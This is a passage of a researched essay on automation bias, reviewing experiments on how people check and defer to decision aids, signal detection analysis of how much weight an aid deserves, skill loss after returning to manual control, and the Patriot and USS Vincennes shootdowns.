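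Skitka then tested whether people dismiss contrary evidence or never look at it. Seventy students imagined being pilots who had heard a bang and smelled smoke. The flight computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Each student decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. When the two were equally reliable, they had no significant preference for the computer. Another 69 students, given a similar story about a car's warning system, also showed no overall preference.

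Skitka inferred that people make commission errors because they act before checking other sources. That may be true of many people, but the stories are weak evidence for it. Readers of a story are told that the computer and the gauges disagree, whereas people at a real display have to notice this themselves. The stories rule out a general preference for computers over gauges, but leave open whether a computer's verdict affects how carefully people read a gauge.

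### Pilots and accountability

Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights with opportunities for both omission and commission errors. Making some pilots more accountable for their performance than others had no significant effect. When the researchers looked at the results afterwards, however, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it against other cues and less likely to make errors.

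The second result does not show that making people accountable works, though managers often find it the more attractive one. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, and the researchers found the pattern only in a post hoc analysis. The comparison in which they manipulated accountability is the fairer test, and it showed no effect. Professional pilots may already feel so accountable that an experimenter can add little.

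Newer experiments with AI-written text have a similar weakness. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments with 1,370 participants. In the first, participants played employees of a marketing agency who had to accept or reject four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two posts contained errors, such as a claim that the shop was open around the clock. Some participants read that they had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others read that a basic check would do and that no manager would look at the posts.

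Participants who felt less accountable scored higher on a measure of complacency, and those with higher scores accepted more of the wrong posts. Felt accountability had no direct effect on acceptance once the analysis included the complacency score. The same pattern appeared in a version with 160 retail workers who checked an AI summary of customer reviews. These analyses have the same problem as the comparison among pilots, because they used participants' own ratings of how accountable they felt. Accountability may well make people check more, but these studies offer little reason to think it changes how people interpret what they find.

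### Looking without overruling

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) could test Skitka's explanation in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* because their software recorded which readings each participant opened. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, they had to identify its cause and send the right repair order. The screen hid each reading until the participant clicked on it, then showed it for 10 seconds. Participants also had to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

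Three groups of 14 students had an aid that diagnosed faults, and a fourth group worked without one. The students had passed a test on identifying every fault, and the experimenters had explicitly warned those with an aid to check its diagnoses. The aid was right about 18 faults in a row and then wrong about the next. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without one identified the same fault correctly.

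Eleven of the 18 students who followed the aid had opened every reading they needed to discover the error, and those readings clearly contradicted the aid. Failure to look can therefore explain only the other seven cases. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, which suggests they had noticed that something did not fit. Students who followed the aid spent no longer than usual. The two groups had taken about the same time per reading on the earlier faults, so a supervisor could not have used those times to predict who would miss the error.

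In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each of 88 new students had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, and asked what they had seen. Eleven students had accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis implied, although it had been much lower. The fifth knew about all the contradictory evidence but followed the aid anyway, and could not give a clear reason. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

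Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". They suggest that people keep making routine checks after they have stopped paying attention to what the checks show. The recall test cannot quite prove this, because a student might have read the nitrogen flow correctly and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis. The pilots that Mosier and colleagues studied also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. In both explanations the aid's answer displaced the evidence, but the students would have stopped judging for themselves during the check in the first and after it in the second.

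Across both experiments, 16 of the 29 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened all the evidence against it. The numbers are small, and only five people in the second experiment looked at everything and still followed the aid. An organisation that uses software logs to prove that its reviewers open every file would have counted all 16 students as careful.

Seeing the aid fail made students much less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. In the second experiment, 9 of 44 students who had never seen it fail did so, compared with 2 of 44 who had seen it fail once at the start. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times before the critical error made no significant difference. Among students who worked with the aid for four half-hour periods, those who had seen an early failure opened 97% of the necessary readings on correctly diagnosed faults, and the others opened 92%. This gap seems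 too small to explain the whole difference in errors, so students who had seen a failure may also have read each figure more attentively.

The form of the aid's advice may also matter. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on the wings or tail. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids improved pilots' decisions when the advice was right, but when it was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, often because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action. Manzey and colleagues found no such pattern in their own first experiment, where between 36% and 50% of each group followed the wrong diagnosis regardless of how much else the aid did. With only 14 people in each group, they could easily have missed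 a difference between the aids.

### How much weight an aid deserves

A good aid deserves some weight, so a reviewer who changes her mind because of it has not necessarily made a mistake. Researchers can use *signal detection theory*, a mathematical account of decisions made from uncertain evidence, to calculate how much weight to give the aid.

Suppose that a reviewer examines X-ray images of bags, and that each image gives her an impression of danger that can be scored on a scale. Harmless bags score 0 on average. Bags with a threat in them score higher on average, and both kinds vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages is the reviewer's *sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well she can tell threats from harmless bags. The score above which she stops a bag is her *criterion*, written c. With Φ for the share of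 a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value,

catch rate = Φ(d′ − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−c)

A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion puts c at 1, halfway between the averages. She catches Φ(1), or 84%, of threats and stops 16% of harmless bags. A threat and a harmless bag are equally likely to produce an image at c, so the ratio of those two likelihoods, the *likelihood ratio*, is 1 there. She stops any bag whose image has a higher ratio. We assume this is the right policy when she works alone, given how common threats are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

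Now give her an aid that detects 90% of threats and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless bags. It shows "all clear" for 10% of threats and 90% of harmless bags, so an "all clear" is nine times as likely for a harmless bag as for a threat. To justify stopping a bag after an "all clear", the image has to outweigh that information, which raises the required likelihood ratio from 1 to 9. If L stands for the required ratio, the criterion becomes

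c = d′/2 + ln(L)/d′ = 1 + 2.197/2 ≈ 2.10

She now catches Φ(2 − 2.10), or about 46%, of the threats that the aid missed. That is little more than half as many as she would have caught alone, even though she has studied every image as carefully as before and used the aid exactly as she should.

After an alarm, the same reasoning lowers her criterion to about −0.10, and she stops 98% of the threats that the aid has flagged. Her overall results are better than those of either the reviewer or the aid alone:

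| Policy | Threats caught | Aid's misses caught | Harmless bags stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 84% | 84% | 16% |
| Aid alone | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Reviewer gives the aid its correct weight | 93% | 46% | 7% |
| Separate checks, and either can stop a bag | 98% | 84% | 24% |

A reviewer who uses an aid sensibly therefore loses some independence, even if she is not lazy, because she clears some bags that she would have stopped on the image alone. If she instead ignores the aid and either of them can stop a bag, she still catches 84% of the threats the aid misses, but the organisation has to search 24% of harmless bags instead of 7%. Which policy is better depends on how bad a missed threat is compared with a search, but no organisation can have both the accuracy of the third row and the independence of the fourth.

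The calculation also gives a benchmark for automation bias. In this example, a reviewer who gives the aid the weight it deserves catches 46% of its errors, and a much lower rate suggests that a reviewer is giving it too much. If she believes that the aid misses only 1% of threats when it actually misses 10%, she will require a likelihood ratio of 90 to overrule an "all clear" and will catch only 11% of its misses. An exaggerated claim from the vendor could have this effect even on a reviewer who reasons perfectly.

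All these figures assume that the reviewer and the aid err independently, so that the threats the aid misses are no harder for her than other threats, but often they will be. If the missed threats score only 1 on average instead of 2, she would catch 50% of them alone and 14% after an "all clear". The right discount would also change, because the aid's verdict would partly duplicate information she already had from the image.

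The errors in the laboratory studies cannot be excused as correct weighting of the aid's answer, at least for people who had read the evidence. Skitka's gauges were always accurate and Manzey's readings unambiguously contradicted the wrong diagnosis, so the aid's answer deserved no weight against either. A radiologist's faint shadow is closer to the X-ray example, because the evidence is uncertain and a reader may reasonably let the program's answer decide a close case.

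### Hard cases and quick decisions

An aid's verdict influences a sensible reviewer more when cases are hard, because her own evidence is weaker. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested 36 students on easy and hard cases with right and wrong advice. The students had two seconds to judge whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. In some sessions, a cartoon figure above the shape suggested an answer. One figure was right 82% of the time and another only 50%, which is no better than guessing.

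Students were less accurate when the more reliable figure was wrong than when it was right. Whether the worthless figure was right or wrong made no significant difference to their accuracy, so they had at least learned to give it little weight. Across both figures, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points on hard shapes and 4 on easy ones, compared with right suggestions. Students could see the shape the whole time, so this is better evidence of a change in judgement than a study in which people could avoid looking.

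The true effect may be larger than Zhang and colleagues measured. They excluded four of the 36 students for getting fewer than half of the hard shapes right when the reliable figure was wrong, which they took as a sign that the students were not engaged in the task. But students who simply copied the figure would also have scored this low, and a study of lost independence most needs to keep those students.

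The study's main measure was efficiency, which compares how quickly people answer with and without the aid. If F(t) is the share of answers given by time t, then

C(t) = ln F(t) without the aid ÷ ln F(t) with the aid

A C value of 1 means the aid makes no difference, and a value below 1 means it slows people down. For example, if students had given half their answers by 600 milliseconds without the aid but only 40% with it, C would be 0.76. Correct suggestions left efficiency about the same as working alone. Wrong suggestions reduced it on easy shapes. In a second experiment, which mixed the figures at random, they reduced it on hard shapes too.

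Students therefore did not save time by copying the aid, and wrong suggestions made them slower as well as less accurate. The delay suggests that many of them noticed the conflict between the suggestion and the shape, as Manzey's more successful students did when they spent longer on the readings. The comparison with workplaces is limited because the reliable figure was wrong on almost one trial in five and students received feedback after every answer. A reviewer who sees one error a month has far less opportunity to learn when to reject a suggestion.

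### What workload adds

Most of these studies do not show whether other duties make a reviewer more deferential. Skitka's students all had to steer as well, and Manzey's all had to log carbon dioxide levels and click on an icon. Both experiments show how busy people respond when an aid is wrong, but neither included a group without other duties. Zhang and colleagues varied the difficulty of the main task but gave nobody a second one.

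The best evidence from studies that varied workload is about how much people look. In the Task Battery experiments, participants with other tasks missed failures that people who only watched the gauges detected easily. Manzey and colleagues did not vary the other duties, but they found a similar effect when checking itself took more work. Students completed 98% of the necessary checks when a fault required two readings, and 91% when they also had to intervene in the system to confirm the diagnosis. The drop was largest among students whose aid would carry out the whole repair once they approved it.

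Le and Kunz varied workload in one experiment, but only by describing it to participants. Participants imagined handling a refund request with the help of an AI report that did not mention that a charger was missing. Some read that they had several other urgent tasks, and others that they had few requests and no pressing deadlines. The described workload had no effect on complacency by itself. Low accountability was associated with the most complacency when the task was also complex and the workload high. However, reading about a busy day takes no attention away from the report, and this result concerned participants' complacency scores, not whether they noticed the missing charger. It therefore cannot show how a real workload would affect their reading of the evidence.

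Zhang and colleagues cite further studies that suggest people rely more on aids under pressure. Gamble and colleagues found that highly reliable automation improved accuracy especially when people were under high mental load, and Hoff and Bashir's review reports that people rely more on automation when time is short. Greater reliance could mean that people give the aid extra weight, or that they look at the evidence less or see it less clearly.

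Signal detection theory shows why these are easy to confuse. Suppose that other duties leave the X-ray reviewer less time for each image, so that her d′ falls. She still gives the aid's "all clear" exactly the weight it deserves, and requires a likelihood ratio of 9:

| Sensitivity (d′) | Threats caught without the aid | Aid's misses caught after an "all clear" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 78% |
| 2 | 84% | 46% |
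| 1.5 | 77% | 24% |
| 1 | 69% | 4% |

When the reviewer's d′ falls from 2 to 1.5, her accuracy drops by 7 percentage points if she works alone, but by 22 points on the aid's misses. The aid has magnified a modest loss in her ability to read the image. An observer might conclude that busy reviewers trust the machine more, although the weight she gives it has not changed. An employer who tested the effect of extra duties on unaided reviewers would see the small drop and could easily judge it acceptable.

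The laboratory evidence therefore supports an effect of workload on looking, but it does not show whether workload also changes how much weight people give the aid. To find out, researchers would have to compare busy and undistracted reviewers, with and without an aid, while showing everyone the same evidence for the same time. They could then estimate d′ and the criterion separately. If busy reviewers had a lower d′ but shifted their criterion by the correct amount, they would need more time per case. If they shifted it too far, more time might not be enough, and they might need to form a view before seeing the aid's answer.

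## Whether operators can judge unaided after time away from the task

A reviewer can check an aid regularly, give it no more weight than it deserves, and still miss its errors because she can no longer do the task well herself. The comparisons so far treated unaided performance as fixed. Manzey's students, for example, had just passed a test on every fault they would have to diagnose. But an operator who has watched a classifier sort radar contacts for a year may do worse on her own than she did when it was introduced.

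An operator away from the task can lose both her current picture and her skill, but at very different speeds. The current picture is her knowledge of which contacts are on the screen, where they are heading and which she has already dealt with. It goes out of date within minutes after she hands over the task. Her skill is the ability to tell a fishing boat from a patrol craft by its track, and it would fade over months of disuse. An afternoon's experiment can measure the loss of the picture but not the loss of skill. Researchers call taking a task back from automation a *return to manual*, whether it is planned or follows a failure.

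### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument that automation removes the abilities its human backup needs. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Her argument starts with the designers, who see the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which usually includes watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

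Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use. When an experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level, she makes few adjustments and the output rises smoothly, whereas a beginner overshoots in both directions. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may have become a beginner again, and when the output swings she will find it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged the controls.

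Taking over also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people recall more easily when they use it often. Bainbridge argued that operators develop this knowledge only by acting and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that later generations would not have those skills.

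To judge unaided, operators also need a current picture of the plant. An operator in manual control keeps in mind predictions and decisions about what the plant will do next. Some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this and acts on very little information.

Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, and they then need more skill and less other work than usual. An employer who gives operators secondary duties during quiet hours should therefore ask whether they can drop those duties immediately.

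Bainbridge argued that asking the operator only to watch, and to call an expert if something looks wrong, does not avoid the problem because the expert will be out of practice too. She also cited Mackworth's vigilance research as evidence that nobody can watch a quiet display effectively for much more than half an hour. Plants traditionally made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but she noted that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for deciding which of those decisions to reject.

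Bainbridge concluded that automation gives people a job that only someone still controlling the process could do. The best automated systems need intervention least often, so their operators get the least practice and may require the most spending on training.

Bainbridge argued persuasively that operators lose skill when they stop doing a task, but she gave little indication of how much they lose. She cited evidence that experienced and inexperienced operators perform differently, but no measurement of how quickly an experienced operator without practice declines to the level of an inexperienced one. Her point about superior computers is also too strong for many classifiers. An aid can be better than a reviewer on average and still miss cases the reviewer would catch, as in the X-ray example, where the two made different mistakes.

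Some of the premises also apply more to some reviewers than to others. A radar operator needs both knowledge of the task and an up-to-date picture of the situation. A content moderator has no controls to overshoot and can often judge a post without knowing what came before it, so the picture matters little. But knowledge matters a great deal, because users invent new coded insults, and a moderator who rarely decides cases herself may not learn them.

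### More automation, harder recovery

Researchers divide the work that automation can do into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, recommending a decision and carrying out the action. In content moderation, software might collect reported posts, label one as a probable threat, recommend its removal, and then remove it. The *degree of automation* is higher when software covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

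*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) starts from a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The meta-analysis examined four main outcomes, including *situation awareness*, which means knowing what the system is doing and what is likely to happen next. For each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means the outcome rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell with every increase.

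| Outcome | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a return to manual | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

As automation increased, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people were less aware of the situation and recovered less well when the automation failed. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because the tallest trees fall hardest. The results for workload and situation awareness were borderline statistically significant, and two experiments found better awareness with more automation. The awareness measure also counted omission and commission errors as lost awareness, so it partly repeats the evidence on checking and deference.

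The loss on return to manual control was much greater, with a correlation of −0.90, in experiments comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also selected the action. However, only two of those six experiments appear to have measured return to manual control, so the figure is much less secure than it looks.

The number of other tasks seemed to make no difference to any of these effects. Four of the 18 experiments gave participants a single task, and most of the rest gave them two or three. A comparison between so few experiments on different tasks could easily miss a real difference. If the finding is right, though, a dedicated reviewer loses track of the current situation about as readily as one with added duties. In the Task Battery experiments, by contrast, monitoring became much worse only when people had other work.

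Some researchers doubt that such results predict much about actual workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to criticism from Kaber, another automation researcher, argued that complex technological systems are fundamentally different from simple ones and behave in ways that experiments cannot predict. Their argument is a good reason not to apply the correlations to a particular control room, but it doesn't suggest that operators there would recover more easily.

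### Recovering from a missed conflict

Griffiths and colleagues tested 204 students in simulated air traffic control. The students accepted aircraft into a sector, handed them to the next sector, and looked for pairs that would pass too close. They practised for half an hour without automation, then worked through three half-hour scenarios with it.

For half the students, the automation highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude. Some of these pairs would have passed safely, so the students still had to judge each one and tell an aircraft to climb if necessary. For the other half, the automation found the real conflicts and ordered the climb itself. Both versions failed on the same 6 of 30 conflicts, and the students had to find and resolve those alone.

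Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the missed conflicts, a moderate effect (d = 0.46, just under half a standard deviation). An aircraft flying at 510 knots, a speed that appears in the simulation, covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, and the required separation was 5 nautical miles. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved.

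The students with less automation had judged highlighted pairs throughout the session, so they were in practice at the decision they had to make when the automation failed. They also raised more false alarms. Nobody worked the three scenarios entirely by hand, so the experiment cannot show how much either version worsened performance compared with no automation. The delay also includes both the time to notice that the automation had missed something and the time to work out what to do. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, and some of the 12 seconds may reflect less checking.

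Every three minutes the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. When a student's workload rating was one point above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve the next missed conflict. If that figure is an odds ratio, as is usual for this type of analysis, a student who normally resolved 75% of missed conflicts would resolve about 63%. A one-point rise in fatigue made success 1.40 times less likely, and a one-point rise in trust made it 1.36 times more likely. None of the ratings predicted speed when the two groups were analysed together.

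The workload result may apply to reviewers with secondary duties, but it is a correlation, and no participant was given an extra job. Busy traffic could have both raised the workload ratings and made the conflicts harder to see. The predictors also look unstable. An earlier experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, with 102 students and the same higher-degree automation, found that rising trust slowed recovery and that workload had no effect, whereas the 2025 study found a workload effect and did not reproduce the trust result. An employer could not yet use such ratings to decide who is fit to take over.

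### Returns to manual that cost nothing

Some experiments found no loss in performance. In one, reported in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults worked on the Task Battery in a repeating half-hour cycle. They did all three tasks by hand for 10 minutes, had one of them automated for the next 10, and then did all three by hand again. Their performance was not significantly different before and after the automated period. A longer report with the same title (Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues, 1991), apparently on the same experiment, also found no loss on any of the three tasks.

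This result limits the claim that people lose track of the situation within minutes, but the conditions favoured the participants. They returned to manual control on a schedule, so they did not have to detect an automation failure. They could also understand the gauges, drifting target and fuel tanks at a glance, unlike a radar screen full of tracks whose history matters. Each group had only six people, and participants were still improving at the manual tasks, which could have hidden a small loss in performance.

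A second experiment in the 1992 report suggests that longer exposure to automation does affect how well people monitor without it. Another 24 adults worked for 100 minutes with automated gauges, and the experimenters then switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. Participants whose automation had been constantly reliable began to detect more malfunctions, but still fewer than those whose automation had varied in reliability. The two groups had been equally good at the task by hand before the experiment. The constant group is unlikely to have forgotten how to read a gauge in under two hours, so its members probably kept looking elsewhere out of habit after the automation was switched off.

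Switching too often between manual and automatic control may itself worsen performance. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of US Navy research, includes an experiment in which the tracking task switched between the two several times in 20 minutes. In a preliminary analysis, participants performed worse when there were more switches, but the decline was smaller when they chose the moment to switch than when the computer did.

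### Handing the task back for ten minutes

If people monitor badly because they have been away from a task, giving it back to them for a while might help. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, using the Task Battery over three half-hour sessions with only the gauges automated.

In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for 10 minutes and then returned them to the automation. In another group, only participants whose detection had been poor took them over. Control participants had automated gauges throughout.

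Morrison's collection gives detection rates for what appears to be the same experiment, with 18 participants who were not pilots. In the first 40 minutes, all groups caught about 35% of the automation's failures. After the 10 minutes of manual work, the groups that had taken over the gauges caught about 62%, while the controls caught roughly 30%. The benefit was about the same whether everyone took over the gauges or only the poor performers did.

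The gain shrank over the remaining 40 minutes of the experiment. Another experiment in the collection returned the gauges to people twice, about half an hour apart, and their detection was better overall after the first return than before it. Experienced pilots also monitored better after a period of manual control. They had started from a higher level, though automation had affected them too. In a related comparison, eight pilots caught about 70% of malfunctions under manual control and about 55% of those the automation missed.

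It is less clear why the 10 minutes helped. Participants may have regained a sense of how the gauges moved. They also saw every malfunction, including those the automation would have handled, which may have reminded them that malfunctions were common. Or the change may have broken the habit of ignoring that part of the screen. The control group had no comparable interruption, such as 10 minutes on an unrelated task, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

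Handing live work back to operators also has a drawback, because people working alone miss things that the aid would have caught. Suppose 100 malfunctions occur evenly over 50 minutes. Assume that an operator catches 30% of the automation's misses if it runs throughout. If she instead does the first 10 minutes by hand, assume that she catches 75% of malfunctions in that time, about the manual rate in these experiments, and 62% of the automation's misses in the remaining 40 minutes.

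| Share of malfunctions the automation detects | Missed by both, automation throughout | Missed in total, with 10 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 31 | 18 |
| 87.5% | 9 | 9 |
| 99% | 0.7 | 5.3 |

With a poor aid, the manual period prevents many misses. With an aid that is 87.5% reliable, a level used in several Task Battery studies, it makes no difference, and with a very good aid it adds misses, because the operator misses 5 malfunctions while working alone. These figures assume that detection rates stay the same whatever the aid's reliability, which is unlikely, but a manual period would still add misses with any aid that is much better than the person. Operators could keep practising unaided and avoid most of these extra misses if the aid kept running out of their sight during the manual period and someone compared the two sets of answers before anything irreversible happened.

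### Skill that fades over months

The hand-back experiment is good evidence that a brief return to the task can restore checking, but it did not test lost skill. Its participants did much better as soon as they had the gauges to themselves, so they had not lost the ability. Griffiths's students had practised by hand earlier the same day, so their results have the same limit. Ten minutes of manual work an hour might keep a radar operator aware of her screen, but it would not necessarily restore a skill she had not used since the previous year.

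Bainbridge's argument about skill therefore needs a different kind of test. An organisation would test its reviewers without the aid, on cases with known answers, just before it introduces the classifier and every few months afterwards. It would also test a comparison group that continued to do the work by hand, since the cases may become harder over time. If the reviewers went from catching 84% of threats unaided to 77% after a year, while the comparison group stayed at 84%, the loss of 7 percentage points would be due to time away from the task or to something else that changed along with it, such as the added duties.

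A loss of that size could matter because, as the X-ray example showed, a small fall in a reviewer's unaided performance can hide a much larger fall in the share of the aid's misses that she catches. Giving her fewer duties would help if she is hurried, but not if she is out of practice.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was impossible. A crude simulator is enough to teach a plant's basic behaviour, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended teaching general strategies for working out what is wrong. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. She used the case to show how much people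 value their skill, but switching to manual also gave those operators the practice they would need if the automation failed.

A former operator who stays on as a reviewer is the most favourable case, because she starts with the skill, even if she later loses it. Her replacement may never have sorted a contact without the classifier. An organisation that tests the arrangement with its old staff in the first year will learn very little about how well their replacements can check the classifier's output.

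## Military operators and automated identification

A computer has sorted aircraft from missiles for operators of the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system since it entered service in the 1980s. Because these operators never did the job without a classifier, they resemble the replacement reviewer more than the former operator. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after wrongly identifying them as missiles.

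### How Patriot identified a target

When Patriot's radar detects an object, the computer follows it as a *track*, a record of its position, height, speed and heading. The system also sends the object a coded radio query, which the transponder on a friendly aircraft should answer. Armed forces call this exchange *identification friend or foe* (IFF). The computer then compares the track with stored profiles of threats, such as ballistic missiles, which fall steeply from a great height, and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters. The operators see the result as a symbol on their screens. An operator has to approve a launch in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

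The crew work in a closed cabin and cannot see the aircraft. They can read the track's speed, height and heading and check whether the aircraft answered the IFF query, but this information comes from the same equipment that feeds the classifier, so a fault there misleads both the crew and the computer. The crew can get separate evidence only by asking other units what they have seen.

### The shootdowns of 2003

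Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The Tornado did not answer the IFF (identification friend or foe) query, probably because its transponder had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen.

The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, criticised the stored profile for anti-radiation missiles, which was very broad because it covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the fuller picture of the airspace that other units had. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising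 false alarms. The Tornado's flight path was changing, so the board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's inquiry concluded that the Patriot crews had mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Fox News reported a third incident, in which a Patriot system wrongly tracked another US fighter, whose pilot responded by bombing a radar.

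*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* lists the Patriot shootdowns among the most tragic consequences of automation bias. The Tornado shootdown only partly fits that description. A commission error requires available evidence against the aid's output, and this crew had little. The missing IFF reply appeared to confirm the classification, and the crew had no direct link to the people who could have contradicted it. They could have been more sceptical and waited, but if the track had been a real missile, waiting might have killed them. A reviewer with the same display and the same minute to decide could have judged independently and still fired.

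The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. According to SpaceNews, it found that the systems had too much autonomy and that their crews should have played a greater role in choosing targets. It also blamed poor combat identification and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. More independent crews would have corrected only the first fault, the systems' excessive autonomy and the crews' limited role. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Board as calling the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and says it was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

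The Board nonetheless considered Patriot a substantial success, since it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Both verdicts can be right because real threats were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the war, and Patriot destroyed two aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 sorties. Although that rate is low, there were so few missiles that 2 of the 11 targets in this count were friendly. A crew who saw a missile symbol had much more reason to doubt it than the error rate per sortie would suggest.

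John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for the US Army, gave a broader explanation in 2017. He argued that automation had turned the operators from active controllers into passive monitors, and that the Army had trusted the system uncritically. Crews practised routine drills but gained little of the expertise they needed to recognise when the computer was wrong. Citing his work, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

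Hawley's account fits Bainbridge's argument that people who only monitor a process lose, or never acquire, the ability to take it over. But nobody tested similar crews without the classifier, so we cannot tell from the incidents how much better active controllers would have done with one minute to decide and no reply from the aircraft. The incidents also provide almost no evidence about secondary duties, because the crews' main job was watching and engaging tracks.

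### USS Vincennes

Fifteen years earlier, the crew of an American warship had made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar tracking, identification and weapons control, recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian transponder code. But crew members in the combat information centre, where the crew gather sensor data and direct weapons, reported that the aircraft was descending towards them and identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter.

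*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses this case to illustrate *algorithm aversion*, the rejection of automated advice in favour of one's own judgement. The paper says that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The US Navy's inquiry supports a narrower claim, that the system held correct data about the aircraft's height and code. The inquiry suggested that the crew, under stress, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. They do not seem to have seen the aircraft identified as an airliner and chosen to overrule the system.

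One later explanation is that someone looked up the airliner's original track number. That number had been replaced when the ships' computers merged their data, and reassigned to a distant military aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked it up would have read accurate data about the wrong aircraft. If this happened, better displays would have done more to prevent the mistake than greater trust in the system.

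The Vincennes case is more relevant than the Patriot case to the question of other duties. The captain had to direct a battle against Iranian gunboats while deciding what to do about the approaching airliner, whose entire flight lasted about seven minutes. Heavy workload may have left the crew less time to notice that the reported altitudes were inconsistent, although fear of attack could have made even a crew with no other duties less likely to notice.

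The case also shows that reviewers cannot be judged only by the share of an aid's errors they catch, because the crew went against the system's data and were wrong.

### An aircraft-identification experiment in nine countries

Accident investigations cover only cases that ended badly, so they cannot show how often people follow a wrong identification. Horowitz and Kahn measured reliance in a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each from Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults.

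Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. They had a guide to wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and some features were partly or wholly hidden. They gave an answer, received a recommendation, and could then change their answer, so the experiment recorded their unaided judgement first.

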